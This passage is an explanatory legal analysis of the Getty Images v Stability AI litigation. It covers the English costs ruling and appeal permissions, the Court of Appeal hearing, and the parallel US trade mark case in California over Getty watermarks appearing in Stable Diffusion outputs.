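The main judgment left unclear whether the infringement findings include v2.0. In her December costs ruling, the judge wrote that Getty had succeeded on "v1.x and v2.x", and the undertaking covers both. This suggests that the findings do include v2.0, although she was summarising her earlier findings and nobody had asked her to resolve the inconsistency.

### Who had won?

Both companies welcomed the November judgment. Getty Images (2025) called it "a significant win for intellectual property owners" and said that responsibility for the trade marks "lies with the model provider". It did not mention that the infringement findings covered only early versions of the model. Getty added that it had spent millions of pounds to get this far against one company, and urged governments to make AI developers more open about their training data.

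Stability's general counsel, Christian Dowell, said the company was "pleased with the court's ruling on the remaining claims", Law360 reported. Stability's solicitors, Bird & Bird, titled their account *Stability AI defeats Getty Images’ copyright claims in first of its kind* and repeated the judge's description of the trade mark findings as "extremely limited".

In December the judge had to choose between these accounts, because the loser of an English case usually pays most of the winner's legal costs. Each side had spent more than £7 million, according to *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025). Getty argued that it had won overall because it had obtained an undertaking and would probably receive damages. It called the relief "the real prize" in the litigation.

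The judge did not accept that this was how Getty had presented its case before and during the trial. Leaving passing off aside, Getty had won one claim in part and lost four. She held that Stability was the overall winner because it had avoided injunctions over millions of photographs, the import of its model and Getty's database.

She nevertheless treated the trade mark claim separately. If Getty had brought that claim alone, she said, it would have won overall and recovered most of its costs. She therefore awarded it 75% of what it had spent on the claim. She deducted 25% because Getty had lost on the later models, on the Getty Images Marks for v1.x, on the iStock Marks for v2.x and on the whole of section 10(3). Getty had also failed on what she called its main economic case, that people copied its captions to avoid paying.

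To apply this, the judge needed to know how much of the litigation had concerned trade marks. Getty had gone through the case page by page and arrived at 26.3%, or 20.3% without general costs. Stability had counted paragraphs and arrived at 10.9%, later raised to about 15%. She chose 17.5% and calculated the bill as follows.

| Step | Share of Stability's total costs |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 100% |
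| Less Stability's own trade mark costs | 17.5% |
| Less 75% of Getty's trade mark costs | About 13.1% |
| Payable by Getty | 69.4% |

The third step assumes that the two sides spent similar amounts, which fits Hersey's figures. On costs of £7 million, Getty would owe about £4.9 million. It would have owed the full £7 million if it had lost every claim, so the partial win saved it roughly £2.1 million. These figures are approximate because a costs judge still had to assess the bill. CMS reports that Getty had to make an interim payment of £4,395,656.89.

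Popple and Acton, of the law firm Taylor Wessing, call the trade mark victory "financially pyrrhic". That fits the lawsuit as a whole, but the trade mark claim reduced what Getty owed, most of which came from the copyright and database claims it had lost or abandoned.

### Stability's attempt to appeal

A party in England needs permission to appeal, which a judge gives if the appeal has a real prospect of success or there is some other compelling reason to hear it. Stability asked to appeal the infringement findings on three main grounds, and the judge refused permission on all of them.

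Two of the grounds disputed her findings of fact about watermarks shown to users in Britain. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* (Fairhurst, 2026) points out that such an argument must meet a high standard and that the trial judge will rarely accept it.

The remaining ground concerned the average consumer. Besides its arguments about the purpose of watermarks, Stability said that people who use AI would pay close attention to the Sign. The judge had already found that some would, and could not see how this helped Stability.

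Stability also criticised the judge's reliance on a customer's message to Getty, apparently the one asking whether pictures with iStock watermarks were legal to use. Stability said the message was clearly open to other interpretations. The High Court held that this was the wrong test, because Stability had to show that no reasonable judge could have read the message as she did.

As the judge described them, none of these grounds challenged her finding that Stability, rather than the user, had used the mark. A higher court hearing an appeal on these grounds alone would therefore have had little reason to review that finding, which is the part of the judgment that matters most to other AI companies.

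Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal. Popple and Acton thought it might do so to clarify the risks for AI companies generally, or might prefer to accept a limited defeat and avoid a ruling from a higher court. Getty had prepared a conditional appeal, in which it would ask to challenge the dismissal of its section 10(3) claim if Stability obtained permission.

There is no public sign that Stability applied. When Getty's copyright appeal was about to begin in November 2026, Pinsent Masons described the hearing only as an attempt to make Stability liable for copyright infringement. The trade mark findings therefore appear to be final, including those against Getty.

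### What Getty's appeal can change

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal only on secondary infringement of copyright, where she had held that the model weights are not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. She considered this a new and important question of law on which reasonable lawyers might disagree.

The Court of Appeal listed the case for the week of 9 November 2026, and Pinsent Masons published its analysis that week. No judgment had been reported by early December. Popple and Acton had estimated that judgment would come one or two months after the hearing, which would mean December or January.

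Whatever the court decides about copyright, it cannot find in this appeal that SD XL infringed Getty's trade marks or that v1.4 did not. The appeal also will not settle whether Stability or the user is responsible for a watermark. However, a Getty win would undermine the reason for treating Stability as the overall winner, which might lead to a different costs order.

A copyright win could also give Getty much stronger remedies than the trade mark claim did. CMS mentions damages and an injunction against distributing the model in Britain. But Popple and Acton expect such a win to cover only downloads, because a model that stays on a foreign server has not entered the country. Stability might then be able to keep offering a hosted service. The trade mark findings do cover watermarked pictures that British users saw through DreamStudio, even though the servers were abroad.

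### The American lawsuit

Getty first sued Stability in the United States on 3 February 2023, in the federal court in Delaware, less than three weeks after it issued the London claim. Getty Images' *Amended Complaint* accused Stability of copying more than 12 million photographs and infringing Getty's trade marks. The companies then spent much of the next two years arguing about whether the court had jurisdiction over Stability and what documents each side had to disclose. Daily Journal's *Getty Images sues Stability AI in SF over alleged image theft* (2025) describes these disputes as the background to Getty's decision to leave Delaware.

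On 14 August 2025 Getty withdrew the Delaware case and filed a new one in the Northern District of California, where Stability accepted the court's jurisdiction. Getty Images (2025) repeated the allegation about 12 million photographs and added that Stability had copied other photographs from the websites of Getty's licensees. The Californian case still includes a claim that training the model infringed copyright, a claim Getty withdrew in London.

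In its *Notice of Motion and Motion* (2025), filed in October, Stability AI did not challenge the main copyright claim but asked the court to dismiss the other six without a trial. On 23 April, Judge Trina Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed one of the six and allowed five to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). At this stage an American judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and considers only whether the claim is plausible. Her order therefore supports Getty much less strongly than the London judgment, which followed a trial.

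The table compares the main watermark claims in the two countries. Two further claims under Californian law, for unfair competition and dilution, also continue.

| Claim | What Getty had to prove in London | What it must prove in California | Result of the April order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade mark infringement | An identical Sign for identical goods or services, or similarity and a likelihood of confusion | Use in commerce and a likelihood of confusion | Continues |
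| False designation of origin | Passing off: a misrepresentation that damages goodwill | A false indication of origin that is likely to confuse | Continues |
| Dilution | A reputation and a change in consumers' economic behaviour | A nationally famous mark and likely dilution | Continues |
| False copyright information | No such claim | Knowledge that the information is false and intent to help or hide infringement | Dismissed, with permission to amend |

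To prove infringement in California, Getty has to show a likelihood of confusion even for an exact copy, which it did not have to do in London for the identical iStock watermarks. Courts in California weigh eight factors, including the strength of the mark, the similarity of the signs and any evidence that people were actually confused. Judge Thompson thought that people who saw Getty's distorted mark on a generated picture "might be confused to some extent", which was enough to let the claim continue.

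Stability had also argued that Getty failed to allege any "use in commerce", the American counterpart of the argument about who uses the mark. Getty answered that Stability displays the mark on pictures it makes available to potential customers. The judge allowed the claim to continue without discussing this point separately, so Stability can still argue that it did not use the marks, although it lost a similar argument in London.

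Stability called the false designation of origin claim a copyright claim "in trademark clothing". It relied on *Dastar v Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). The Supreme Court held in that case that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical goods, not the author of the ideas or expression in them. Otherwise a company could use trade mark law to control the copying of creative works. Stability argued in its written submissions that a watermark is part of a picture's content and so falls outside trade mark law.

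Judge Thompson rejected this argument because Getty was complaining of passing off, not reverse passing off. Reverse passing off means selling another company's work as one's own, and *Dastar* restricts claims of that kind. Stability's pictures were its own goods with Getty's name on them. Her order confusingly defines passing off as distributing one's own work without attributing it to the claimant, but her conclusion fits the term's usual meaning. She also noted that confusion about whether the companies are linked is a different harm from copying photographs.

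American dilution law sets a higher standard for the mark, which the general public must recognise so widely that it is a "household name". The standard for harm is lower. Once the owner proves that recognition, the federal statute requires only that the use is likely to cause dilution, whether or not there has been any economic injury.

Getty's complaint cited 2.8 billion searches a year on its website, more than 708,000 customers and eight registered trade marks. The judge considered this enough for now, although Getty had not alleged how many Americans recognise the name. Getty may need better evidence at trial, because the search and customer figures are worldwide and many of the customers are businesses. In an earlier case that the judge cited, Pinterest lost its dilution claim after a trial even though its website had 25 million monthly users. The federal statute normally offers only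 an injunction unless the defendant acted wilfully, and an injunction would be of limited use against models that Stability has retired.

American law forbids knowingly supplying false "copyright management information", such as the wrong owner's name on a picture, with the intent to encourage, enable or conceal copyright infringement. Getty argued that its watermark on a generated picture was false information of this kind. It stressed in its court papers that Stability was "well aware" that the model produced watermarks "very easily".

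The judge ruled that Getty had adequately alleged knowledge but not intent. Getty's complaint seemed to describe the watermarks as accidental by-products of training. The judge contrasted this with a case in which a company had allegedly put its own copyright notice on a website to hide that it had copied someone else's code. Getty had until 7 May 2026 to amend the claim, and there is no public record of whether it did.

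The London evidence may not help Getty much in proving intent. Stability's staff knew about the watermarks before the public release but later tried to remove them, and a visible Getty watermark reveals the use of Getty's pictures instead of hiding it.

### The effect of the London judgment in California

Getty announced on the day of the London judgment that it would use the findings of fact in its American case. An American court is not bound by the finding that Stability infringed British trade marks, since each country's registrations are separate. But the evidence about how the model learned to draw the watermark and the evidence that Stability chose the training data for v2.x are equally relevant there.

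Stability can also use the London judgment. The judge found that Getty had failed to prove that SD XL or v1.6 had shown a watermark to any British user, and saw no evidence that customers had changed their behaviour. Getty has an advantage in California that it lacked in London, because it knows of at least one user in the relevant country, a person in the United States who sent it a batch of pictures with iStock watermarks in October 2022.

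The American case also explains a dispute at the December hearing over whether the London order should describe Getty's abandoned copyright and database claims as "dismissed" or "discontinued". CMS reports that Getty feared Stability would cite a dismissal in the United States under the rule against relitigating decided issues. The judge dismissed the claims but addressed this concern by stating in the order that Getty had abandoned them.

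Judge Thompson gave the companies until 18 September 2026 to gather factual evidence, according to the timetable published on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits. They then had until 19 October to try to settle with the help of a retired judge, Louis Meisinger. These talks are private, and neither company had announced a settlement by early December. If they do not settle, a jury trial is due to run from 18 January to 9 February 2028, about five years after Getty first sued in Delaware.
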